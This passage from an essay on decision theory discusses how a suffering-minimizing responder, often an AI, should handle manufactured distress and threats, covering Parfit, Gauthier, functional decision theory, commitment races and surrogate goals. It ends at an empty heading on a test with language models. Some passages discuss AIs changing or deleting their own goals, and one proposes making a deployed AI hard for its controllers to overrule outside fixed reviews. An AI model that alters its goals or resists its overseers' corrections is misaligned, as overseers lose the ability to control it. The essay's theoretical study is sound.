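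Hooker's code would also tell people to prevent disasters, even when that means breaking other rules. A responder could have a similar clause requiring it to always relieve extreme agony, though this would again reward anyone willing to inflict agony on a third party. The designer has to weigh that risk against the fact that, without the clause, the responder would certainly abandon people in agony who had no such plan, and they will usually far outnumber those who did.

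### Dispositions that are good to have but bad to act on

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit separates what disposition we should have from what we should do once we have it. His character Clare loves her child, and so she gives the child some benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. If only consequences count, she acts wrongly. But it would be worse overall if she loved her child less, so it would be wrong for her to lose the motive she acts from. Parfit calls this "blameless wrongdoing". On this view, a responder may be right to make itself disposed to refuse and still act wrongly each time it refuses somebody whose distress it could have relieved without any further bad effect.

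Gauthier took the opposite position. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), he argued that if it is rational to form the intention to carry out a deterrent threat, it is also rational to carry it out if deterrence fails. He thought we should judge the act as part of the plan, and the plan was the best one available. Functional decision theory, a more recent account of rational choice, recommends against giving in to blackmail for similar reasons.

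Parfit answers with a story about two people on a desert island, each of whom can see how the other is disposed to act. One has a bomb that would kill them both, and uses threats to make the other work as a slave. Becoming someone who ignores all threats would free the slave, so it is rational to do so. Suppose the bomber then makes one more threat anyway, and both will die if the slave ignores it. On Gauthier's view, ignoring it is rational because having the disposition was rational. Parfit finds that impossible to believe. The slave had good reason to risk ending up here, but that gives no reason to die once it has happened.

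Gauthier later gave up part of his view. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that it is rational to continue with a plan only if we can still expect to do better by continuing than if we had never adopted it. Someone who has promised to return a favour usually passes this test, because they are better off for having received the favour even after returning it, but someone whose threat has failed usually doesn't.

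Gauthier's later test supports continued refusal in only one of the two examples in this debate. In the original case of A and B, if A becomes more sensitive despite the rule of even splits, keeping to the rule leaves total suffering at 53, but it would have been 49 if the responder had never adopted the rule. The plan has failed, so the responder should give A the larger share. In the example with many claimants and a equal to 2, the responder still faces 10 cases after announcing its refusal, but it would have faced 30 without the policy. Continuing to refuse leaves 100 units of suffering instead of 120, so the responder should keep to the plan even though it didn't deter everyone.

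That seems a sensible place to draw the line for a policy as a whole, but it doesn't answer Parfit about a single person whom the responder could help without weakening the policy. Helping that person would lower the total from 100 to 94 and wouldn't change how any claimant behaves. Parfit is surely right that a suffering-minimizer has reason to do it. But a responder that looks for such cases may come to see them everywhere, and claimants will try to make their own cases look like this one.

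The disagreement also matters in practice. A responder that agrees with Parfit regards its refusals as mistakes that it was useful to be disposed to make. If it can change its dispositions, it will be tempted to do so whenever somebody is suffering in front of it, and claimants who know this won't be deterred. A responder that agrees with Gauthier won't have this temptation. Parfit would say this shows at most that believing Gauthier could be useful, since a theory can be true even if it implies that we should believe a different one.

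### An AI that makes the same decision many times

When a nurse makes an exception for one patient, few others may hear of it. An AI that gives the quiet room to someone who describes their pain in a particular way will probably give it to anyone who copies the description. Because one model answers a very large number of people, its decision about one claimant is close to a decision about all similar claimants. It is therefore less able than a human helper to make the isolated exception that Parfit's argument supports, and has more reason to think in terms of policies.

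Consistency is an advantage in itself if the worked example is roughly right. Suppose half of a city's charities answer manufactured cases and the other half refuse. With a equal to 2, total suffering is 140, more than if all answered or all refused. One AI applying one rule would avoid that, but it would also repeat any mistake everywhere it was used. If its designers believed that a was 2 when it was 1, the AI would refuse everybody and leave 100 units of suffering where it could have left 80.

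An AI doesn't need courage in Buchanan's sense either. If its objective already applies to policies, it has nothing to overcome when it refuses. An AI that judges each response separately, and doesn't expect its answer to affect later claimants, has the Samaritan's weakness whether or not it feels compassion, because it always ranks relief above refusal. Making it more intelligent would help it foresee how its answers affect later claimants, but wouldn't help when they have no such effect.

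A commitment also has to be believable. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a one-off game where ordinary self-interested players would betray each other. Each program can check that the other will cooperate before doing so itself. If claimants could read an AI's rule in the same way, they could verify that it would refuse. But a large language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which researchers can only partly interpret, so an office worker complaining about noise couldn't predict the model's response from its published weights. A written policy is easier to read, but the model may not follow it.

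Claimants can test an AI more thoroughly than they can test a person, because they can put the same request to it in hundreds of different ways with little effort and without the embarrassment of pestering someone. If the AI really does refuse, they will soon find out, which makes its commitment easier to believe than a human's. They will also find any wording that works and pass it on. An AI following a rule that leads it to refuse 99 percent of the requests in a developer's tests could therefore still grant most of the requests that claimants actually make.

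Finally, whoever controls the AI can change it. Someone visibly distressed by a refusal can appeal to the developer or the public, who may be as soft as Buchanan feared. Delegating to an AI therefore removes the Samaritan's dilemma only if the people who control it can't easily overrule it. Yet they need to be able to correct it, because they may have failed to notice how many innocent people the rule turns away, or overestimated *a*. One compromise would be to review the rule at fixed intervals, using evidence from all the cases, and not reopen it over any single case. A claimant would then gain little by suffering more today, though a large enough group could still try to influence the next review.

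## The view that threats of suffering should be refused

A policy of refusal was hardest to defend when someone was already in agony and the responder could help without encouraging anyone else. A threat is easier to refuse in one respect, because a threatener who expects refusal may never cause the suffering. But if the threatener goes ahead, the victim may be someone who had nothing to do with the dispute.

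### Threats, warnings and needs

Suppose four people want the office's quiet room. One asks for it. Another says the hum is giving them a headache, which is a report of need. A third says they will have a migraine by noon if they stay at their desk, which is a warning in Schelling's sense. The fourth threatens to sit beside B all afternoon with an alarm ringing unless they get the room.

The Alignment Forum post *Extortion and trade negotiations* defines the difference by how each side ranks the outcomes. The victim's surrender has to be the best outcome for the threatener and leave the victim worse off than if the threatener had never approached them. Carrying out the threat has to be worse for the threatener than dropping the matter. The person with the migraine doesn't meet this last condition, because they can't choose to end the migraine.

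Someone who threatens suffering usually doesn't want to cause it. According to Slantchev's lecture notes *Credible commitments*, a promise requires its maker to give something up if it succeeds, while a threat does so if it fails. Someone whose threats always succeed can therefore threaten terrible things every day and give up almost nothing.

B did nothing to cause the alarm, so holding people responsible for their own distress doesn't help here. Because a suffering-minimizer cares about everyone's suffering, the threatener can use any person or animal within reach as a hostage, not just something that belongs to the minimizer.

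### How likely the threat has to be

In March 1959 the strategist Daniel Ellsberg gave a lecture that treated blackmail and nuclear deterrence as examples of the same thing. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) models coercion as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can punish or accept. Complying brings a sure loss, while resisting brings a loss only if the threatener punishes. The victim's critical risk is the chance of punishment at which complying and resisting are equally bad. It equals the loss from complying divided by the loss from being punished.

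A and B again each have distress 10, and a responder has 10 units of relief. An outsider demands 4 of the units for a purpose that relieves nobody, and threatens to cause 40 units of suffering if refused. If the responder complies, A and B get 3 units each instead of 5, and total suffering rises from 25 to 49. If it refuses, the total stays at 25 unless the outsider carries out the threat, which raises it to 65. Complying adds 24 and punishment adds 40, so the critical risk is 24/40, or 0.6. Judged by itself, a single concession reduces expected suffering only if the outsider is more than 60 percent likely to carry out the threat.

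The responder should never give in to a threat of less than 24 units. But the critical risk falls to 0.1 for a threat of 240 units and to 0.01 for a threat of 2,400, so a threatener can make up for being hard to believe by threatening something worse. Slate (2013) describes a December 1958 bank robbery in which an old woman put a glass of colourless liquid on the counter and handed the teller a note saying it was acid. Acid would have harmed the teller so much more than handing over the bank's money that even a small chance of the note being true was a good reason to comply.

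Threats are hard to believe because the threatener would lose something by carrying them out. Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat more believable. The threatener can bind themselves irrevocably, put up something they will forfeit if they back down, leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, or seem irrational. Some of the earlier examples of manufactured suffering use the first method. Once the interest group has built AIs that suffer when exposed to certain political views, it has no further decision to make, and the AIs will suffer unless other people give way.

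### What a concession invites

Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. Bob's critical risk is 0.1, meaning that he does better on average by paying if he thinks the chance that she will press the button is above 10%. If Alice is sure to press it when he refuses, she gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he doesn't, so the threat is worth making if she thinks he is more than one-third likely to pay. The more readily Bob pays, the more reason other people have to threaten him.

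The same thing happens to the responder. Suppose it has a fresh 10 units to divide each year, and this year's threatener is 70 percent likely to carry out the threat of 40. Conceding looks slightly better, because it adds 24 units of suffering while refusing adds 28 on average. But if the concession leads someone to make the same threat next year, and the responder concedes again, the two concessions add 48, which is more than the 40 that refusing would add if the threatener were certain to act. With this year's threatener, refusing is better if concessions bring, on average, more than one further threat for every six made.

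Several threats at once are worse than one. After the responder has given up 4 of its 10 units, giving up another 4 raises total suffering from 49 to 81, so the critical risk for a second threat of 40 is 0.8. The responder then has only 2 units left, so it can't meet a third demand of this size. Baumann thinks competing threats probably don't work very well, because they make a general policy of refusal more attractive, but they also make it more likely that some threatener will act.

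Baumann identifies several other factors that make extortion more or less attractive. The last column of the table applies them to a suffering-minimizer.

| Factor | Threats are more attractive when | Position of a suffering-minimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | The threatener has much to gain and little to lose, and the harm is large compared with the demand | Weak, because harm to anybody can serve as the threat |
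| Effect on onlookers | Ruthlessness earns respect and doesn't put off trading partners | Strong if it has a reputation for refusing, weak if it has one for paying |
| Prediction and commitment | The threatener can make a binding commitment and the victim can't | Depends on how believable its policy is |
| Counterthreats | The victim can't retaliate | Weak, because retaliation causes more suffering |
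| Public attitudes | Most people give in, or don't object to extortion | Depends on the society around it |
| Shared values | Only the victim cares about the harm | Strong, because almost everyone objects to torture |
| Preparation | The victim hasn't planned ahead | Strong if its designers settle the policy early |

Baumann also mentions whether the two sides can communicate, how averse they are to risk, whether the victim can conceal what it values, and whether it can fake compliance. An AI with a published objective can't conceal much about what it values.

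Counterthreats can be powerful. If Bob had a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and was certain to press it after she pressed hers, carrying out her threat would cost her $2,500. The threat would then be worth making only if he were more than five-sevenths likely to pay. But a suffering-minimizer that hurts people in return only adds to the total suffering. It would do better to take away what the threatener wanted, for example by banning them from the quiet room for a year.

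The number of possible threateners also matters. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* finds extortion effective when one extorter faces many potential victims. It contrasts this with a single victim facing many extorters, like a government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists. An AI that serves a whole office, or millions of users, is in the government's position. Many potential threateners can learn from each answer it gives, so it has more to gain than most victims from being known to refuse.

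### Refusing with the letter in hand

A responder that knew it was facing its last threat would have no reputation to protect, but under functional decision theory it may still have reason to refuse. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent should consider what would follow from each answer its decision procedure could give, including how anyone who predicts that answer would behave. Under causal decision theory, the standard rival, the agent considers only what the act itself would cause.

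In one of their examples, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1 million if it came out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to ruin herself, so she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A victim who follows causal decision theory pays, because the program is already running and $1,000 is much less than $1 million. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she runs the program. A victim who follows functional decision theory refuses, reasoning that the blackmailer wouldn't have run the program if she had expected a refusal, and is therefore rarely blackmailed.

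This depends on how well the blackmailer predicts. If she has a 0.09 percent chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. Above 0.1 percent, functional decision theory recommends paying, so it doesn't recommend refusing every threat. In our example, refusing the threat of 40 units is the better policy if the chance that someone makes it anyway and carries it out is below 60 percent. For a threat of 24,000 units, that chance would have to be below one in a thousand.

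The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and thinks its advice is wrong. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines that you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and that you are certain never to face such a choice again. He thinks you should obviously pay, because you can no longer avoid the blackmail. His argument resembles Parfit's objection to Gauthier, and he admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

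The disagreement matters less to a designer, who can decide how an agent will respond before anyone makes a threat. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that if an agent may face this sort of blackmail, it is better to build one that refuses. Even causal decision theory would have an agent give something up for the chance to commit itself to refusing, if it knew someone was about to steal its source code. Schwarz would build an agent that also cares about something else, such as pride, so that it prefers mutual ruin to submission. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) similarly suggests that an AI could deter blackmailers by publicly changing its goals so that giving in would be a serious loss.

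A suffering-minimizer with pride would no longer care only about suffering, and its designer would have to decide how much suffering the pride was worth. If giving in counted as an extra 20 units of suffering, conceding would count as 44. The responder would then refuse a threat of 40 even if it was certain that the threatener would act, but it would still give in to an equally certain threat of 50.

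A policy of refusing threats can allow some concessions. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) recommends conceding at random, just rarely enough that the threatener expects to do worse by making a threat than by not making one. Suppose one person proposes how to split $10, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Someone offered $4 instead of a fair $5 should accept slightly less than five times in six. The proposer, who keeps $6 if the offer is accepted, then expects slightly less than the $5 from a fair offer.

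By the same reasoning, Bob can safely pay Alice a little less than a third of the time. If pressing the button cost her $9,000 instead of $500, he could pay almost nine times in ten. If a threatened harm of 40 is certain to follow a refusal, a responder that concedes a third of the time would reduce the expected harm to about 35. This works only if the responder knows roughly what the threatener would lose by acting. Samin advises refusing if one knows nothing about that loss. The responder could not safely concede at all to a sadist who would enjoy carrying out the threat.

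### When the threatener goes ahead anyway

A refusal deters only people who believe it. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observes that some threats are convincing in themselves, while others look like bluffs until someone makes them convincing. Churchill's vow to fight on the beaches was of the first kind, since nobody thought he had to work out whether it was the right policy. Refusals differ in the same way, and an agent known to care only about suffering will seem to be bluffing when it says it will let people suffer.

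Refusal might not deter threats even if each side could predict the other perfectly. The threatener may give up because it foresees a refusal, or the victim may give in because it foresees that the threatener is bound to carry out the threat. Baumann sees no obvious reason to expect one outcome over the other. Baumann also cites an argument that the side that is worse at predicting has an advantage, because it can make commitments that the other side will recognize. An AI that predicted people much better than they could predict it might therefore be easier to threaten.

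Some threateners will carry out their threats even if they expect the responder to refuse. They may want to be feared the next time, or they may enjoy it. Suppose a responder that always concedes gets 100 threats, and its concessions add 2,400 units of suffering in total. A responder known to refuse gets only two threats, but the threatener carries out one of them. Refusing is the worse policy if that one act causes more than 2,400 units of suffering. A government might accept the extra suffering to keep its independence, but a suffering-minimizer values independence only if it prevents suffering later.

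The responder could make an exception for enormous threats, but people would then know how much suffering to threaten. The exception is safest where few people could make such a threat believable. Most claimants in an office couldn't, but powerful AIs might, which is the situation that worried Sotala and Gloor.

Giving absolute priority to extreme suffering doesn't settle whether to refuse threats either. A responder with this priority would give up any amount of ordinary relief to make an act of torture slightly less likely today. It would also give up any amount to refuse today's threat if refusing made torture slightly less likely overall. Its decision would depend on small differences in probability that it has little hope of estimating.

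The harm that refusal can do is easiest to see with hostages. Suppose captivity causes 10 units of suffering, a ransom adds 24, and a captor who gets no ransom always inflicts another 40. Ten kidnappings then cause 340 units if the ransoms are paid. Each kidnapping causes 50 if they aren't, so refusal is better if it prevents at least four of the ten. A policy of paying can therefore cause more suffering than refusing, even if every captor releases the hostage as promised.

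Baumann considers a case in which terrorists demand $1 million for the release of an American journalist. Paying would encourage other groups and make the terrorists more powerful, so Baumann favours never paying, but says this follows from the circumstances and isn't a matter of principle. Under this policy, the journalist still bears a terrible risk for the sake of people who will never learn they were in danger. Everyone might have agreed to the policy in advance if they were all equally likely to become hostages, but reporters and aid workers in war zones are much more likely to be taken hostage than the people who decide the policy.

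### When both sides commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents who look only at consequences are drawn into this sort of race. They will threaten anyone they expect to submit, and will submit to believable threats themselves unless their reputation matters enough. Each therefore gains by committing before the other, which may mean committing before it has thought carefully.

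A commitment to refuse threats can have the same result. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit early on to resisting and punishing bullying. One treats any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a different mathematical definition of a reasonable bargain. Many years later they meet, each sees the other as a bully, and they go to war.

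Two sides can also commit before either sees what the other has done. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource before learning of the other's demand. They could avoid the conflict by each promising to withdraw a demand that is incompatible with the other's. But each might fear that the other would exploit the promise by asking for more, and so keep its demand unconditional. One proposed solution is a surrogate goal, meant to redirect threats towards something harmless.

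This is a serious problem for the argument from functional decision theory, which depends on the blackmailer predicting the victim's policy and adapting to it. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) asks why the threatener should adapt to the victim when the victim refuses to do the same. If both sides ignore whatever would weaken their bargaining position, they are playing Chicken again. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but doesn't think the usual arguments justify much confidence in this.

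If one side has committed to refusing threats and the other to punishing refusal, people suffer and neither side gains anything. This danger is small in an office, because few employees can bind themselves to doing anything dreadful, and employees have little to gain by threatening an AI that has already announced it will refuse. The danger is much greater between powerful AIs. Announcing a refusal policy early reduces it, but the wish to commit early also leads agents to commit before they have thought enough.

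### Disputes over what counts as a threat

A policy of refusing threats needs a way to recognize them, but extortion looks a lot like ordinary bargaining. Alice and Bob are in effect negotiating over what he will pay her to leave the button alone. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* compares someone who won't accept less than $80 of a shared $100 with someone who holds out for $50, and with a barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays. All of them withhold something until they get what they want.

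Baumann separates extortion from trade by asking what each side would do by default. Trade leaves both sides better off than they would be by default, while an extortionist threatens to leave the victim worse off. But people can disagree about what the default is. For example, a law that punishes bystanders for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion if a selfish person would by default have walked past. Baumann thinks people accept such laws because most people benefit from them.

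A commenter on Samin's post warned that someone who ignores all threats will also ignore a mortgage lender's notice that it will repossess the house. Samin agreed that this isn't a threat if the lender is acting in its own interest and not to influence the borrower. By this test, a nurse who says she will resign unless her shifts get shorter is giving a warning if she would really rather leave and making a threat if she is bluffing, though her employer hears the same words either way.

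Another commenter pointed out that a driver should swerve to avoid a boulder, since boulders don't respond to incentives. This gives people a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin answers that the driver should swerve for natural boulders but not for those that somebody set rolling to make drivers swerve. Cultivated distress raises the same problem, because refusing the music lover can't change the sensitivity they now have. On Samin's view, the responder should still deny the music lover extra relief if they trained their ear to get the room, and grant it if they trained it for love of music. This is close to Cohen's objection to people who exploit others, and it requires the same knowledge of a person's motives.

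If the responder mistakes a threat for a need, it wastes some relief and attracts more threats. If it makes the opposite mistake, it leaves someone in distress and may also accuse them of blackmail. A claimant who describes what will happen if nobody helps is usually giving the responder information it needs, so a conditional statement about suffering is weak evidence of a threat.

### People who threaten to hurt themselves

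In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling describes a man who comes to the door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A threat to harm oneself is normally unconvincing because the threatener would suffer most of the harm. It becomes believable when the person seems desperate, and a desperate person probably needs help.

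In the model, when an outsider took 4 units without using them to relieve anyone, total suffering rose by 24 and the critical risk for a threat of 40 was 0.6. In a second case, A instead demands 4 extra units and threatens to hurt themselves.

| Who makes the demand | Total if the responder refuses and nothing happens | Total if it concedes | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider | 25 | 49 | 0.6 |
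| A, with distress 10 | 25 | 41 | 0.4 |
| A, with distress 14 | 53 | 53 | 0 |

Conceding does less damage when the threatener is in distress, because the units still relieve someone. In the last row, A's distress is really 14 and the responder has been dividing relief evenly. Conceding then does not increase total suffering, even if A would never have carried out the threat. The best division would give A 2 extra units, so even before making the threat, A had a good claim to half of what they demanded.

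A responder could try to ignore the threat and give A whatever their need would have justified without it. If A's distress is 14, A gets 7 units, and threatening gains them nothing. But the threat is also evidence of need, so a responder that disregards it will miss some people who are in real danger and had no other way to make that known. If the responder instead gives more because it takes the threat as a sign of greater distress, others will learn to make such threats.

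Here too, it helps to offer things of no use to anyone who only wants the room, such as company or urgent medical care. The responder can offer these to everyone who talks of hurting themselves, without first judging who means it, and decide separately who gets the room. This doesn't work when the noise really has made the person desperate and they need the room itself. The responder should then usually accept some exploitation, since the person may do themselves permanent harm, and giving up a quiet room for a few hours is only a small inconvenience to other people.

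A child who threatens to hold their breath for sweets is in less danger than an adult in despair, because the child soon has to breathe. This is why the parents can refuse. Kokotajlo, whose friend did this as a toddler, asks how badly it would have gone if she had been able to commit herself to it. An adult in despair may have no such safeguard, so the same refusal could be disastrous.

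## The view that threats should be redirected to a harmless target

Refusing a threat leads to suffering only if the threatener carries it out. Some researchers accept that this will sometimes happen and look for a way to ensure that nobody suffers when it does. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed one such method in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

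### The platinum sphere

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of someone who wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and who might therefore pay anyone who threatens to kill them. This person decides to also care strongly about something pointless, that nobody should make a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. This is a surrogate goal, an added goal that is harmless if thwarted and is meant to draw threats away from what one really cares about. An extortionist can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere. If the target refuses and the extortionist makes it, nobody dies.

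People can't easily decide to care about platinum spheres, although Baumann wonders whether strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books work in a similar way. A developer, however, could give an AI such a surrogate goal from the start.

In our model, an outsider demands 4 of the responder's 10 units of relief and threatens to cause 40 units of suffering. Suppose the designer has made the responder consider it just as bad for a threatener to burn $1,000 of their own money as to cause that suffering. The table shows the resulting total suffering, ignoring any regret the outsider feels about the money.

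| What happens | Threat to cause suffering | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| The responder concedes | 49 | 49 |
| It refuses and the outsider backs down | 25 | 25 |
| It refuses and the outsider goes ahead | 65 | 25 |

The responder treats the last row as equally bad in both columns, so it still gives in at a critical risk of 0.6, and the outsider is just as likely to get the 4 units. Suppose the responder receives ten such threats and concedes to five, and the threateners carry out three of the other five. Without the surrogate goal, the concessions add 120 units of suffering and the executed threats add another 120. With it, only the concessions add suffering. Baumann says the method doesn't stop people from losing resources to extortion or extortionists from gaining power from the proceeds.

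A surrogate goal could greatly help a responder that often refuses threats, but it does nothing for one that always concedes, so the method works best alongside a policy of refusal. However, threateners who go ahead even when they expect a refusal may not accept a harmless substitute, such as burning money. That won't satisfy a sadist, and it may not frighten future victims.

Baumann also considers surrogate goals whose violation would do some good. A responder might dread donations to a hospice, so an extortionist whose demand was refused would have to donate to one to carry out the threat. Baumann thinks this version is especially fragile, and the responder would also need to avoid opposing ordinary donations.

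### What the harmless target has to be like

A surrogate goal shouldn't affect what the agent does when nobody is threatening it. An AI that hated people burning money might waste effort campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. An aversion to platinum spheres of one exact size would avoid this problem because such spheres are so rare. The agent could also care about the surrogate only when someone uses it as a threat, but it would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary bargaining, which is hard.

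The surrogate must also be separate from what the agent already cares about. If it were "prevent murder", a death threat would target both goals. This condition is hard for a suffering-minimizer to meet because it cares about everyone's pain, including the threatener's. If the threat is to run suffering minds on a computer, an equally large computation that produces no feelings might work as the surrogate. Baumann suggests choosing something that can grow without limit, such as a sphere that the agent considers worse the bigger it gets. Someone who wanted a stronger threat could then make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

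If the harmless threat is much cheaper to carry out than the real one, more people will make threats, and if it is more expensive, they will stick to the real one. Baumann wants a surrogate goal to be "threatener-neutral", meaning that it makes threatening the agent neither more nor less attractive. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni adds a small incentive to use the surrogate. For example, the agent might respond to a threat to burn $1,000 exactly as it would to an equally believable threat of real harm that would cost the threatener $1,010. The threatener then saves $10 by choosing the harmless threat and loses no bargaining power.

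A general commitment to refuse threats, by contrast, makes threateners worse off, which gives them a reason to punish the agent for adopting it. Baumann therefore suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that any punishment also falls on the harmless target.

Finally, threateners have to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate. If they don't, they will threaten the original goal, and the agent will be no better off. Baumann's main worry on this point, in the later post *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, is that we usually learn what someone values by watching what they do. A responder that spends all day relieving pain clearly cares about pain, but if its surrogate goal never interferes with its work, nobody sees any evidence that it cares about banknotes. It could protect some banknotes to convince people, but that would use resources that could have relieved suffering.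 The better solution is an AI whose goals outsiders can inspect, though today's large language models are hard to inspect in that way.

These conditions are harder to meet when several agents share a goal. In Baumann's example, a family wants one of its members to live, and each relative adopts a different surrogate. A death threat still puts pressure on all of them, while a threat against one relative's surrogate affects only that relative, so the extortionist may prefer the death threat. The same problem would arise if many AIs minimized suffering, since a single threat of torture would put pressure on all of them. They would need to agree on a surrogate, but each might try to choose one that attracted fewer threats.

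### Agreements that help whoever would have won

*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) studies a more general idea, for games in which each person sends a representative to play for them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves everyone at least as well off as before, however the representatives would have played, so nobody has to predict who would have won.

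*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of Chicken. Each pair of numbers gives the first driver's payoff, then the second's.

| Outcome | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only the second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the first swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
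| Neither swerves | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |

The drivers agree to play the game on paper first, then to take safer actions and make payments according to the result. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so a driver who would have dared before has just as much reason to dare now. Both drivers can accept this deal because neither does worse, whatever the outcome. If both expected to win, neither would agree to toss a coin for who swerves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that proofs of this kind usually assume that people play games with the same structure in the same way.

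A surrogate goal has almost the same effect even if only the target adopts it. The threatener wins the same concessions, and an executed threat does less harm. This is also attractive to two AIs that can't agree on what is fair, since neither has to accept the other's view. However, there may be several safe Pareto improvements, and each side may hold out for the one it likes best. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that allowing payments makes such agreements possible more often but tends to make it harder to choose between them.

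The argument has another gap, which DiGiovanni credits Oesterheld with identifying. An agreement can be better than playing the original game without being better than every other instruction someone could give their representative. A surrogate goal is an improvement for a responder that would otherwise give in to some threats and refuse others, but that doesn't show it is better than refusing all threats, which might prevent most of them from being made.

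### When the threatener knows something the target doesn't

A designer who doesn't know a threatener's circumstances can't easily make two threats equally attractive to carry out. One extortionist may be terrified of the police, while another may have no money to burn. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this with two numbers that only the threatener knows: θ_O, their payoff from carrying out the original threat, and θ_S, their payoff from carrying out the surrogate one. The threatener chooses the surrogate if θ_S is higher.

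If a threat would do harm T and the threatener carries it out with probability p, the surrogate goal spares the target an average harm of p × T × P(θ_S > θ_O). But if carrying out the surrogate threat is a smaller loss for the threatener, the surrogate goal also strengthens their bargaining position. Baumann assumes the two sides reach the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing the gains from a deal. The target then gives up an extra α/2 for each unit by which the threatener's loss is smaller, where α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how credible the threat is.

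In Baumann's example, θ_O and θ_S are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and θ_S is higher by μ on average. The table gives some values for α = 1. The last column uses p × T = 4, as when a threat of 40 has a 10 percent chance of being carried out.

| μ | Chance that the threat targets the surrogate | Average extra concession | Net benefit to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 | 1.72 |
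| 1 | 76% | 0.60 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 | 2.66 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 | 2.43 |

When the two threats are equally difficult to make on average, half of threateners still threaten the original goal. Making the surrogate easier to threaten attracts more of them, but past a certain point the target loses more than it saves. Making the surrogate easier still is worthwhile for very harmful threats, and Baumann thinks the gain could plausibly outweigh the loss if T is large.

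This probably understates the downside for an AI that serves many people. The model starts with one person who is already making a threat, and leaves out anyone who starts making threats because they have become easier to make.

### Taking harmless threats less seriously

The method works only if the agent responds to the harmless threat as it would to the real one. But once threats are harmless, everyone on the target's side has a reason to resist them.

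Critics illustrate a problem with this view using a merchant whose caravans cross bandit country. A caravan gets a payoff of 3 if it gives in to armed bandits and −2 if it resists them. Suppose the merchant promises that the caravans will treat harmless weapons like real ones, and the bandits switch. Giving in to a bandit with a harmless weapon brings 4, but resisting brings 9. If more than half of the bandits have switched, the merchant does better by ordering every caravan to resist. Bandits who expect this will keep their real weapons, and if the merchant has already given the order, people get killed. Caravans can also come to resist without anyone planning it, because merchants who happen to employ stubborn guards will make more money, and others may copy them.

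Oesterheld accepts that this is a real constraint. DiGiovanni quotes him as saying it would be a problem if he made many decisions over the next 20 years, such as how to train his AIs, knowing that he would use surrogate goals anyway. But he thinks some arrangements avoid this problem. For example, two people in a dispute could sign contracts that pay their lawyers as if the harmless outcomes were the real ones. A client might beg the lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would lose money by obeying. The client could still hire a more aggressive lawyer from the start, although Oesterheld doubts it is easy to tell how aggressive a lawyer is.

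The order of decisions therefore matters. DiGiovanni argues that if an AI adopts the surrogate goal first and then decides how to bargain, it has something to lose and won't want to provoke threats. If its makers settle its demands first, they have nothing at stake and may demand too much. One condition under discussion is that an agent should demand no more than it would have if it had known the other side would refuse to take part.

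A suffering-minimizer is especially tempted to refuse when the threat is to burn money, because conceding adds 24 units of suffering and refusing adds none. If the responder judges each act only by the suffering that results, it will refuse every time, and the outsider will go back to threatening people. To avoid this, the responder must either care about the money for its own sake, which means it no longer minimizes only suffering, or judge its policy as a whole. Baumann notes that an agent that judges whole policies wouldn't need a new goal, because it would already treat the harmless threat as serious if that were part of the best policy. The same reasoning leads functional decision theory to recommend refusing blackmail, but here it can recommend conceding to prevent a harmless event.

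An agent that acquires the new goal may then change its goals again. It might delete the new goal to avoid being threatened, or add another surrogate goal to protect its platinum-free world. Yudkowsky thought this ruled the idea out. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its goals as they are, but admits it isn't clear how to build this in.

### A test with language models

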